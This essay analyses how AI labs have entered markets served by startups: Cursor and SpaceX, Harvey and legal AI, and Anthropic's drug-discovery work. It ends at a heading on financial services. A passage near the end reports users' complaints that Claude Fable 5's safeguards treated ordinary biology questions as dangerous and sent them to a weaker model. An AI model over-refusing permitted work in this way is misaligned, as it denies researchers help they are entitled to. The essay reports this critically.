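Cursor's costs rose as its agents took on longer tasks. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and an agent that reads many files and retries its edits can use millions of them. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (July 2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those rates, a task in which the model reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $12.50, before any discount for text it had already processed. Two such tasks would cost more than a $20 monthly subscription.

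In June 2025 Cursor had tried to limit this risk by changing its $20 plan. Instead of 500 fast requests a month of any size, subscribers would get $20 worth of model use at API prices. Some used it up quickly and faced unexpected charges, and on 4 July the company apologised and offered refunds. The change tied Cursor's income more closely to its costs, but it also made clear to customers that they were paying mostly for another company's model. That gave developers who wanted only Claude a reason to consider buying it from Anthropic.

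Cursor also trained its own models. In October 2025 it released Composer, designed for agent work inside its editor. In February 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, and in April Cursor began a training partnership with SpaceX. The partners released Grok 4.5 in July. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* describes training data full of code, science, engineering and mathematics. Axios lists the model's price as $2 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. The task that cost $12.50 with Opus would cost $4.60 with Grok 4.5 if both models used the same number of tokens.

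SpaceX claimed that Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, though not the largest and latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei had told Kamath that buyers want the best model and care little about price. If that were true of programmers, a cheaper but weaker model would not have helped Cursor much. But Cursor could use Grok for routine edits and Claude for hard problems. A developer working only in Claude Code could not split the work this way. When Grok 4.6 followed in August at the same price, SpaceX doubled the usage included in Cursor for a week, according to the technology site tbreak.

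Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, argues that developers picked Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model they used. Anthropic has a reason to steer Claude Code's users towards Claude, whereas an independent editor could offer whichever model was best that month. Offering models from several labs also gave Cursor some protection against a price rise or a poor release from any one of them, but much less against a new and stronger model that only one lab had.

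### The sale to SpaceX

Alongside the April partnership, Cursor gave SpaceX an option to buy it for $60 billion. In a sponsored article published by The Information in May, Alex Baker, a partner at the accounting firm PwC, said the deal pointed to a shrinking moat for AI companies that specialise in one field. He said many well-funded startups had claimed that training their own models made them different, but that this difference was eroding. He thought the lasting advantage was in the orchestration layer, the software, such as Cursor's harness, that coordinates models and tools for a particular kind of work.

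SpaceX did buy the company. Dina (2026) reported a binding agreement on 16 June in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. It came days after SpaceX had raised $75 billion in what was then the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion*. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* that Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary on 14 August. The $60 billion price was more than double investors' $29.3 billion valuation of Anysphere the previous November. SpaceX paid entirely in shares, so what the sellers eventually make depends on its share price.

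Cursor's main explanation for the sale was its need for computing power. SpaceX would give it access to what Cursor called the world's largest fleet of GPUs, the chips used to train and run models, and so to stronger models that cost less to run. Cursor had about $2 billion in annualised revenue when it decided to sell, a size few startups will ever reach, but by its own account it was better placed to get such models inside a group that owned the chips.

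The sale soon threatened the neutrality that Ehsan describes. On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its upcoming Astra model (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*). It said that Musk's companies had broken its contracts before. OpenAI later extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models available and includes Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

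Anthropic kept supplying Cursor throughout. Axios notes that SpaceX leases computing capacity to Anthropic, and the research firm IDC (2026) suggests that this gave Anthropic a plausible reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX, whatever it thought of Cursor as a competitor. A startup with no computing capacity to lease to Anthropic could not count on continued supply.

On 30 November SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build, the name of its existing terminal tool. It kept Cursor's harness, which Bonifacic credits with making the product popular (*Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The harness now also runs the terminal tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX gave up a well-known brand but kept the software around the model, which fits Baker's view of where the value lay.

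### Whether Cursor was a wrapper

In 2023 Cursor was close to what Amodei later warned against. It was a free editor with added features that ran on someone else's AI. It had no licence, no exclusive data and no power over its suppliers. Any group of good programmers could have built something similar, and several did.

By the time Amodei spoke to Kamath, the description no longer fitted. Cursor had a harness that developers liked, a model of its own and about $2 billion in annualised revenue. It had thickened its product, as Olson recommends, and unlike Jasper it did so while customers were still arriving. The best evidence for this comes from after the sale, when Cursor brought SpaceX $608 million in revenue between 14 August and the end of September, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), which cites SpaceX's filing with the US securities regulator. That pace would bring in about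 $4.6 billion a year, more than twice the February rate, although Claude Code had been on the market for a year and a half.

The $608 million is revenue, however, and doesn't show how much Cursor kept after paying for models. The $60 billion price doesn't prove that Cursor has a moat either, since investors valued Jasper at $1.5 billion a month before ChatGPT came out. SpaceX had its own reasons to pay a high price, as it was trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding and could pay in newly listed shares. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Cursor among the sources of SpaceX's $7.6 billion in AI revenue for the third quarter. Cursor contributed about 8 per cent of that, from roughly half a quarter.

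Customers may also be able to leave fairly easily. According to 凤凰网, the terminal version of Grok Build can import a developer's Claude Code settings and resume old sessions from Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. SpaceX offers this to win customers from its rivals, but they could do the same. The software has also become easier to reproduce. SpaceX says a small team working with several AI agents rewrote Cursor's window for managing agents in weeks, when it had expected the job to take months. The new window no longer depends on the internals of Microsoft's editor, so Cursor relies less on the free code it started from. A competitor with the same agents could presumably work just as fast.

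Cursor was therefore a successful wrapper that stopped being one, first by building more of the product itself and then by joining a company that makes models. Its success offers much less encouragement to startups that want to stay independent on the application layer. tbreak now describes the market as three integrated groups, with SpaceX owning Cursor, OpenAI owning Codex and Anthropic owning Claude Code. That leaves out GitHub Copilot, an older rival owned by Microsoft. Anysphere's founders and investors did extremely well from ignoring worries about wrappers in 2023. A founder trying to repeat that success in coding would now have to compete with all of these companies while paying some of them for models.

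## Legal software: Harvey and Claude's legal tools

Harvey sells AI software to law firms and companies' legal departments. It was Kamath's example of a business that OpenAI might displace. OpenAI launched a legal product less than seven months after the interview. By then Anthropic and Google had launched theirs, and Harvey had more than 3,000 customers.

Harvey started as a wrapper. In 2022 Winston Weinberg, a first-year lawyer at the Los Angeles firm O'Melveny, and Gabe Pereyra, a former research scientist at Meta and DeepMind, tried GPT-3. According to Fortune (2025), they used it to build a chatbot that answered legal questions from Reddit, and emailed the result to OpenAI. OpenAI's startup fund later invested in Harvey (SiliconANGLE, *Harvey raises $300M in funding for its legal AI assistant*, 2025). This made OpenAI Harvey's supplier and one of its investors, as well as a possible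 competitor.

### What a law firm buys from Harvey

Suppose a law firm's client wants to buy a manufacturer. The seller opens a data room, an online folder of 6,000 contracts, and the client wants to know which suppliers could cancel if the manufacturer is sold. A junior lawyer loads the contracts into Vault, Harvey's document store. She opens a Review Table, where each row is a contract and each column is a question. Harvey has a model read the contracts and fill in the answers, with citations to the supporting text. She checks the doubtful answers, asks for a memo in the firm's usual format, and shares it with the client through a guest account.

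A better model wouldn't replace the document store, because it would still need somewhere to find the contracts. But most of a firm's files are already in systems such as iManage and NetDocuments, which Claude can now search directly. Reading a whole data room reliably is harder. Harvey tested models on due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before a purchase, with up to 80 million tokens of documents per task. No frontier model or standard coding agent met more than 43.8 per cent of the grading criteria. An open-weight model in a harness that let it delegate reading to sub-agents met 46.1 per cent, and 60.1 per cent after further training. Harvey designed both the test and the system that did best on it. A frontier lab could also train its own models to delegate this way, so a better model may well replace this part of Harvey's work.

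Permissions are different because a model can't work out from the documents alone who is allowed to see them. A large firm may act for two rival companies, so it sets up "ethical walls" that stop lawyers on one matter from opening the other's files. These walls become more valuable as agents search more files without supervision, because the firm could lose both clients over a single leak. But Harvey's competitors can respect them too. According to Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026), Claude's connections to iManage and NetDocuments follow each firm's existing access rules. Latham & Watkins, a Harvey customer, is helping OpenAI design ethical walls for its legal product.

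Better models also invent fewer court cases, which reduces the need for citation checking, but they still have to look up whether a judge overturned a case last week. OpenAI's legal product, Astra for Law, is the general model GPT-6 Astra with a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, reports that in a comparison OpenAI published, it passed a correctness check on 54 per cent of 200 research questions, while the same model with ordinary web search passed on 38.7 per cent. The 15-point gain came entirely from the index and instructions, which is good evidence that such additions matter. Since OpenAI supplied them itself, the result does little to show that a startup has to.

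OpenAI got its case law from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. Harvey got cited answers through a June 2025 alliance with the publisher LexisNexis, according to Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat*. In legal research, the publishers that own large, edited databases are probably the best-protected companies.

Harvey also applies each firm's playbooks, which set out the contract terms the firm will accept and the alternatives it will offer to those it rejects. Playbooks become more useful as models improve, because a more capable model can follow them with less supervision. But they belong to the law firm, which can give them to another supplier. Several of Anthropic's newer legal tools begin with a short interview in which Claude learns a team's playbook and house style, which makes it easier to switch.

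A firm that had paid to train a model on its real files would find it harder to switch, because it would have to start again. Harvey and a partner, Engram, trained a small model on about 100 million tokens of invented client files. The model found relevant earlier work about as well as leading frontier models did, at a tenth of the cost per query. Harvey has so far presented this as research.

Someone also has to persuade a firm's partners, the senior lawyers who own it, to change how they work. Harvey employs lawyers from large firms to design and evaluate the product, and it places "legal engineers" inside customers' teams. Better models won't remove the need for this persuasion and may increase it, since each release changes what a lawyer can safely delegate. Harvey's strongest competitor here may be Microsoft, because lawyers already write in Word and don't need to be persuaded to open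 a new program.

### The fall in share prices

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic announced 11 free, open-source plugins for Claude Cowork. One reviewed contracts, sorted non-disclosure agreements and tracked compliance. *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* reports that Damien Behan, innovation and technology director at the law firm Brodies, described this plugin as effectively a set of prompts that would work with any model. By that description, the plugin was itself close to a wrapper.

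Investors reacted the following Tuesday, 3 February, though they had hardly responded to the launch of Cowork itself in January. The technology site DIGIT reported the drops in share price listed below, except LegalZoom's, which Goodman reports.

| Company | Known for | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | online legal documents | nearly 20% |
| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw legal database | 18% |
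| RELX | LexisNexis legal database | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | legal software and publishing | 13% |
| London Stock Exchange Group | financial markets and data | 13% |
| Sage | accounting software | 10% |
| Pearson | educational publishing | nearly 8% |
| Experian | credit reports | 7% |

RELX had its largest one-day fall since 1988, according to eWEEK's *Anthropic’s Legal AI Tool Debut Hits European Data Company Shares* (2026). Goodman puts the loss over five trading days at more than $285 billion for Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer "and related legal technology stocks". That total must include many other companies, because if the group fell 18 per cent, it would have been worth about $1.6 trillion beforehand.

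A share price can fall this far without the company losing any customers. Investors often value a steady business by dividing next year's profit by the gap between the return they want and the growth they expect. If they want 9 per cent and expect profits to grow by 5 per cent a year, the business is worth 25 times that profit. If they lower their growth forecast to 4 per cent, it is worth 20 times that profit, a fifth less. Michael Kennedy, who leads legal technology research at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that the sell-off was probably "more a bet against future growth than against survival".

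The shares had other problems too. Thomson Reuters had lost nearly half its value over the previous year, according to *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* (Marchese, 2026). An analyst quoted in the article thought investors were moving money towards computing power and were already worried that AI would reduce the need for software licences. Marchese saw the plugin as a threat mainly to the company's workflow software, and less to its database.

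On 24 February, the day Kamath published his interview, Anthropic presented Thomson Reuters as a partner, and LexisNexis said it had added the legal plugin to its own AI product. Thomson Reuters shares rose 11 per cent and RELX shares rose 5.5 per cent, recovering only part of their losses. Goodman's article, written after the rebound, mentions no law firm that had cancelled a contract because of the plugin.

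LegalZoom is a possible exception to the recovery. *The Claude Crash and Its Lasting Impact* (Killacky, 2026) compared it with Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer up to early May, and found that only LegalZoom had kept falling after the first drop. Its shares were 34 per cent below their price at the start of the year. Investors had a plausible reason to single it out, because it sells simple documents to people without lawyers, who can ask Claude for something similar. However, the fall in its share price doesn't show how many of those customers had left.

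### What the labs launched next

On 12 May, Anthropic released 12 plugins for particular kinds of legal work, such as employment and litigation, and more than 20 connectors, which let Claude use other companies' software. LawSites (2026), a legal technology blog, called the February plugin relatively modest in retrospect and the May release "more like the main event". Anthropic said lawyers had become the most engaged Cowork users of any office profession.

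This fits the test suggested by the example of Claude Code, which is whether a lab's own employees do the work. Anthropic's in-house lawyers review supplier contracts, answer privacy questions and check product launches, and there is a plugin for each task. In Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates*, Tommie Tavares-Ferreira, chief strategy officer at Lawtrades, called the tools "a clear win" for in-house teams that are short of money, though she still saw a role for specialised products.

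OpenAI worked around its lack of experience with law firms by sending engineers to work inside several of them. At Sullivan & Cromwell, they helped build a tool that compares a new deal with the firm's playbooks and earlier agreements, then proposes changes. Harvey's legal engineers do much the same job, and OpenAI could afford to hire many more such engineers.

Astra for Law followed on 17 September. OpenAI said Harvey and its rival Legora would be able to build on it through the API, but gave no release date or price for the API version. Selected law firms could use it in ChatGPT immediately, so for a while OpenAI's direct customers had a legal product that Harvey could not yet offer its own customers.

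Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October, becoming the fourth large company to enter the legal software market, after Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes all four products as following essentially the same model, with legal skills, connections to specialist software, and a promise that lawyers can get more done without leaving the platform. Harvey competes with Microsoft but is also one of the partners that supply it with plugins, and Microsoft's in-house lawyers use Harvey.

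The labs have continued to add to these products. Anthropic's *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) announced more tools and connectors on 28 October. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) reported on 17 November that an updated version of Astra for Law ranked first on a test derived from Harvey's benchmark. OpenAI also let every ChatGPT Enterprise customer request access.

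### Harvey before and after

Harvey's growth sped up during this period. The December and March valuations below come from Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026), and the latest figures come from *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). Harvey's March revenue is an estimate. *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that revenue roughly doubled in the following six months, and the estimate is based on that.

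| Date | Valuation | Customers | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $5 billion | over 330 | no figure |
| December 2025 | $8 billion | no figure | no figure |
| March 2026 | $11 billion | 1,300 | about $200 million |
| September 2026 | $15.5 billion | over 3,000 | over $400 million |

Investors therefore raised their valuation of Harvey by more than a third within two months of the sell-off. They also backed Legora, a Swedish company whose product runs on Claude. Soon after the sell-off, Legora was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $5 billion to $6 billion, and Sacra reports that it later raised $550 million at $5.6 billion. Its chief executive, Max Junestrand, had dismissed the comparison with Anthropic's plugin, saying that hundreds of leading legal teams used Legora's platform for real client work.

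Average revenue per Harvey customer fell over the six months, from roughly $154,000 to $133,000, so the new customers were probably smaller than the old ones. By September Harvey served 80 of the 100 highest-ranked American law firms, so much of its future growth will have to come from smaller firms and in-house departments. Those customers are the most likely to find Claude or Copilot sufficient.

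Between March and September, Harvey's valuation rose by about 40 per cent while its revenue doubled, so investors went from paying about 55 times revenue to 39 times. Colliander (2026), in *AI-bolaget som tar över advokatjobben värderas till 140 miljarder*, writes that valuations in legal AI are rising faster than revenue, but at Harvey the opposite happened over this period. Its price is still very high and makes sense only if the company keeps growing quickly for years.

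Harvey has also moved from using only OpenAI's models to using a mixture from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2026 it introduced Tenet, its own version of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey calls Tenet a research preview, and according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Harvey was still using GPT-6 Astra to draft documents in late September. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* was therefore premature in concluding that Harvey had "stopped renting" its models.

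Tenet completed almost twice as many of Harvey's test tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, which implies it fully completed slightly fewer than one task in five. The cost savings may matter more than the scores. Another open-weight model, which Harvey trained for Review Tables, beat the strongest alternatives on answers and citations at about a tenth of the cost per cell. That gives Harvey a better margin than a startup that has to send every contract to a frontier lab. But Harvey used no customer data in this training, so a rival with enough money could download the same open-weight models and pay lawyers to write similar exercises.

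### How much the growth proves

The case for workflow and trust as a moat rests on what customers did after February. A law firm could download Anthropic's plugin for free, and from May it could connect Claude to its own document system. Harvey still gained about 1,700 customers between March and September. Lawyers remain responsible for work they do with AI, and Anthropic warned that a licensed attorney should review its plugin's analysis before anyone relied on it. Jasper's customers took no comparable risk when they used ChatGPT to write advertisements. A law firm therefore has good reason to pay extra for citations it can check quickly and for a supplier that other large firms have already examined.

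But Harvey's latest figures date from 9 September, eight days before OpenAI launched Astra for Law and five weeks before Microsoft launched Copilot for Legal. Jasper, too, announced a large funding round shortly before its supplier released a competing product. Early versions of the labs' tools may not have had much use yet. Microsoft said more than 1,800 people who tried its legal agent over six months had generated nearly 100,000 edits. That is about 55 edits each, or two a week, and they rejected roughly three in ten.

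Stanciuc reasonably argues that law firms are unlikely to keep paying for software they don't use, but more than half of Harvey's customers in September had joined since March. If those customers signed contracts for a year or longer, as buyers of business software commonly do, they won't have to decide whether to renew until at least March 2027. Harvey's growth is strong evidence that February's plugin did not replace it. It is much weaker evidence that the products OpenAI and Microsoft launched in the autumn won't, because most of Harvey's customers chose it before they could compare it with those products.

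## Biology: the field Amodei said Anthropic would be inefficient at entering

In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei tells Kamath that it would be "really inefficient" for Anthropic to do biological discovery itself, because most of its employees are not biologists. Just over five weeks after the interview came out, news broke that Anthropic had bought a team of computational biologists. By September 2026, Anthropic had its own laboratory and was trying to discover drugs.

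Amodei argued that a company with few biologists would spend more than a specialist to make the same discovery, so it would do better to sell the specialist a model. That holds only while Anthropic has few biologists and Claude can't do much of a biologist's work, and both conditions were already changing when he spoke.

### What Anthropic was already selling

Anthropic had entered the life sciences in October 2025, four months before the interview, with Claude for Life Sciences, which connected its existing models to software laboratories already used. CNBC's *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost* (2025) describes a product for reviewing literature, developing hypotheses, analysing data and drafting submissions to regulators. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, whom Anthropic had hired a few months earlier to lead its biology work, told CNBC that the field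 was now "a big investment area". He said he wanted a meaningful percentage of the world's life science work to run on Claude, as was already happening with coding.

Three weeks before the interview, Anthropic announced partnerships with two research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Jonah Cool, who leads such partnerships at Anthropic, is a cell biologist and geneticist by training, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). Amodei was presumably right that most of his staff were not biologists, but he didn't mention that Anthropic had hired some to lead a business it expected to become large.

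His remark did not contradict any of this, because selling research tools is different from doing the research. That distinction is reassuring for a startup developing a medicine, but much less so for one selling software for reading papers or analysing laboratory data, since Claude for Life Sciences already did both. Amodei spoke of the whole "bio-cross-AI space", which includes both kinds of company.

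### What a drug company has that a model lacks

A startup that wants to treat a muscle disease picks a target, usually a protein that affects the disease, and looks for a molecule that will bind to it. A general model trained on published research can suggest both the target and the molecule. The startup then has to make the molecule, test it in cells and animals, run trials in people and persuade a regulator that the results are good enough.

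Most of the time needed to develop a drug comes after a candidate has been found. In The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, says it takes about 12 years to get a finished drug candidate to approval. He thinks AI could sharply reduce the roughly 40 per cent of that time that goes to gathering information and running operations. The rest is the time that cells, animals and patients take to respond, and he doesn't expect that to shrink much. His forecast of seven or eight years fits this estimate, since 60 per cent of 12 years is a little over seven.

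Most drug candidates also fail. Narasimhan puts the success rate at 8 per cent, so a company needs 12 or 13 candidates on average for each approved drug. He thinks better predictions could double the rate, which would still leave about five failures for every success. An employee of Noetik, a company that applies machine learning to the clinical stage, argues in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* that the industry rarely lacks interesting ideas, but that testing each one is very expensive.

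The tests produce data that a general model has never seen. Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that home in on a particular organ, simultaneously tracks how millions of candidate molecules spread through a living body. According to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), Manifold Bio had Claude rank possible targets by criteria the company had learned from its own unpublished results. A competitor could subscribe to the same product but would have to repeat years of experiments to get the criteria. Records of failures are especially hard to replace because journals publish few of them.

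Claude can also draft regulatory filings, but a regulator wants evidence from trials, and a newcomer has to produce its own. In the United States, the maker of a new biological drug gets 12 years in which the regulator won't approve a copy that relies on the original's data. A patent, which usually lasts 20 years from filing, stops rivals from selling the molecule even if a model could design it quickly. But better models weaken patents by making it easier to find a different molecule that hits the same target.

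These protections are stronger in some parts of biotech than in others. Kamath asked Amodei which industry he would invest in, and he chose biotech, which he thought was "about to have a renaissance". He was optimistic about peptides, short chains of amino acids that a designer can change one link at a time. Each link can be any of 20 standard amino acids, so there are more than 10 trillion possible chains of ten links. A model that searches them well is valuable, but it also makes it easier for rivals to copy a startup whose main skill is designing peptides. Amodei also mentioned CAR-T, in which doctors remove some of a patient's cells, engineer them to attack a cancer and put them back. A company selling that treatment needs hospitals and a way to process living cells, so a rival can't catch up just by having a better model.

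### Coefficient Bio

Reports that Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio appeared on 2 April 2026, 37 days after the interview. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* credits The Information and the journalist Eric Newcomer with reporting that Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock. TechCrunch's sources confirmed that the deal had closed but would not discuss the price, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic moves deeper into biotech with reported Coefficient Bio deal*.

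Coefficient Bio had eight people. According to Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, they were building AI tools to plan a company's drug pipeline, identify targets, design molecules and choose a clinical trial strategy. Nathan Frey, the chief technology officer, had led a team at Prescient Design, the computational biology unit of the drugmaker Genentech. Aris Theologis, the chief executive, had been chief business officer at another biotech company, Evozyne.

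The price works out at $50 million per person, but it was about 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's $380 billion valuation, according to *Anthropic buoys biotech ambitions with $400 million acquisition*. Most of Anthropic's staff still weren't biologists after the eight joined, so Amodei's description of his workforce stayed true. But his conclusion didn't follow from it, because a company can enter a field with a small group of experts who know what to ask the models to do. Anthropic has kept adding to that group. John Jumper, who helped develop Google DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, recently left for Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

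Anthropic may already have been considering the purchase when Amodei spoke, since deals of this size often take longer than five weeks. If so, he had good reason not to mention it. Either way, a founder who relied on his answer would have had very little warning.

Coefficient's founders did well because their expertise was scarce enough for Anthropic to pay a great deal for it, though it did not keep Anthropic out of biology. Few startups can plan on the same outcome, and those selling similar tools now compete with Coefficient's team at a much larger company.

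### Drug discovery at Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Science on 30 June. A scientist asks a question in ordinary language, and a coordinating agent divides the work among specialist agents, which can use more than 60 ready-made skills and connections to scientific tools. Another agent checks the citations and calculations. Each figure comes with the code that produced it, so others can repeat the analysis. Stephen Francis, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Anthropic that some genetic analyses took roughly a tenth of the time they used to. His group checked the results independently. Anthropic chose which users to feature, so their experience may be better than average.

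At the launch, Anthropic's head of sales and marketing for healthcare and life sciences, Zubair Jandali, said Claude could now "run the work". In January, the company had claimed only that Claude could help. Anthropic announced that it would also look for drugs itself, starting with neglected diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. It said this fitted its mission and that first-hand experience would help it build better models and tools. Buntz added that the programme should give Anthropic credibility with the drug companies it sells to. Kauderer-Abrams did not say what Anthropic would do with a promising drug, and Buntz concluded that the company was "not really" a drug developer yet.

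Working on neglected diseases limits Anthropic's direct competition with its customers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* still expects drugmakers to worry that a technology company could create and sell medicines. It also calls sweeping conclusions premature and notes that large drugmakers have their own AI tools. Anthropic could easily switch to other diseases, since most of what a team learns by designing a drug for a rare condition would be useful for a common one.

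Lacking a laboratory is less of a barrier to entering biology than it seems. Anthropic had no suitable lab when it tested whether Claude could design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Adaptyv Bio runs an automated laboratory that accepts protein designs through a website or an API. It reported that the Claude models matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks, though it was describing work for a client. Any startup can rent the same service, and so can its competitors, but the tests still take weeks, however good the software is.

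Anthropic then built a laboratory anyway. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported on 18 September that the company had a "wet lab", a place for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Kauderer-Abrams confirmed it. The research group that uses the lab had existed only since that spring, so a rich company can evidently equip itself for early research in months. Making a drug to the standard required for human trials, and recruiting hospitals to test it, would be much harder.

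The laboratory also gives Anthropic the same advantage in biology that Amodei had claimed it had in coding, where its own staff use the product. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), a single team now does everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. The team can see where the model fails in experiments and try to fix it. In February, Anthropic mostly lacked that kind of knowledge, which its API customers had.

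In October Anthropic described partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, including the large drugmaker Bristol Myers Squibb and the startups BigHat Biosciences and Generate Biomedicines. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) also says Anthropic's own programmes include rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, quotes the company's view that it can best find the bottlenecks by getting "deeply involved in real drug programs". In February Amodei had argued nearly the opposite, that Anthropic should stay out because of the amount of specialist work involved.

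Anthropic now tells its shareholders that AI could greatly speed up progress in medicine and potentially cure diseases such as cancer. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) quotes this claim from the prospectus for the company's November share sale.

Clinical trials remain a biotech company's best protection. When he launched Claude for Life Sciences, Kauderer-Abrams said that AI could not shorten them, according to Dataconomy. Anthropic could skip the wait by buying a company whose drug is already in trials, as large drugmakers often do, but the price would reflect the years of work and the evidence collected so far. The biotech company might lose its independence, but its owners would be paid, unlike the owners of a wrapper that loses its revenue to a competitor.

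### The enzyme and the Copenhagen team

On 23 September Anthropic announced the first result from its new research group. About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases, and one of them noticed a pattern of repeats around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic compared this to the discovery of CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, which biologists first noticed as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. It said its scientists had given only high-level direction. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, noted on the day of the announcement that nobody knew what the system did.

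Some biologists thought Anthropic was claiming too much. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, explains that the enzyme was already known and that the agents had flagged an uncatalogued pattern around it. One biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. The criticism also matters commercially. Patent offices generally require an invention to have a practical use, so a pattern with no known function gives Anthropic very little to protect or sell.

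Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, raised a more serious problem when he said his team had already found the pattern. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, he said the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that work. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, and he doubted that the AI had made the discovery independently.

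Anthropic denied that its team had learned from the conversations. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway.

The similarity of the findings is weak evidence of a leak, because two teams looking for oddities near the same kind of enzyme could easily find the same one, particularly if they searched the same databases. Anthropic's denial may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without access to its systems. The dates of Mestre's conversations, the contents of Claude's training data and the full instructions to the agents would do much to show whether there was a leak.

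A biotech company has to decide what unpublished data to share with Claude before it knows whether Anthropic, which has its own biology laboratory, will become a competitor. Such data gives the company an advantage only while competitors can't see it. Claude Science reduces the exposure by leaving large datasets on the customer's own computers and sending Claude only what each step of the analysis needs. This helps a company whose advantage lies in millions of measurements more than one whose advantage is a single observation, such as an odd repeat next to an enzyme, because the analysis may need to send Claude that observation.

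### How companies building on Claude have fared

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and its customers. Veeva, which makes software for life science companies, says on Anthropic's page *Claude for Life Science Teams* that its AI product combines its own applications, data and expertise with Claude. Amodei recommended this kind of business, but the page is marketing for Claude and gives no sales figures for Veeva's product. Udinmwen reports that Claude cut the time for reviewing pharmaceutical documents by 89 per cent. Claude Code also helped scientists shrink components of a cancer therapy by 70 per cent while increasing cell activity tenfold. The companies concerned benefit from these gains, but their competitors can buy the same help.

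Some customers have had trouble getting that help. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, users complained that its safeguards treated ordinary biology as dangerous and passed their questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. One said the model became "a bit dumb" when asked about AI for Alzheimer's disease. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports Anthropic's reply that Fable 5 had handled 95 per cent of cases itself in testing, and that the company was working to reduce false alarms. If each request had an independent 5 per cent chance of going to the older model, a project with 20 requests would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one going there. A company whose software depends on Claude can't fix that itself, even if it has good biologists.

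It is too early to judge the startups that are developing medicines. Only nine months passed between the interview and December 2026, and Narasimhan's optimistic forecast for a single drug is seven years. Anthropic has no drug on the market, so these startups can't have lost sales to one. Companies that sell software to laboratories could already have lost customers to Claude Science, but testimonials on Anthropic's website are unlikely to show such losses.

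## Financial services: regulation as a barrier to entry

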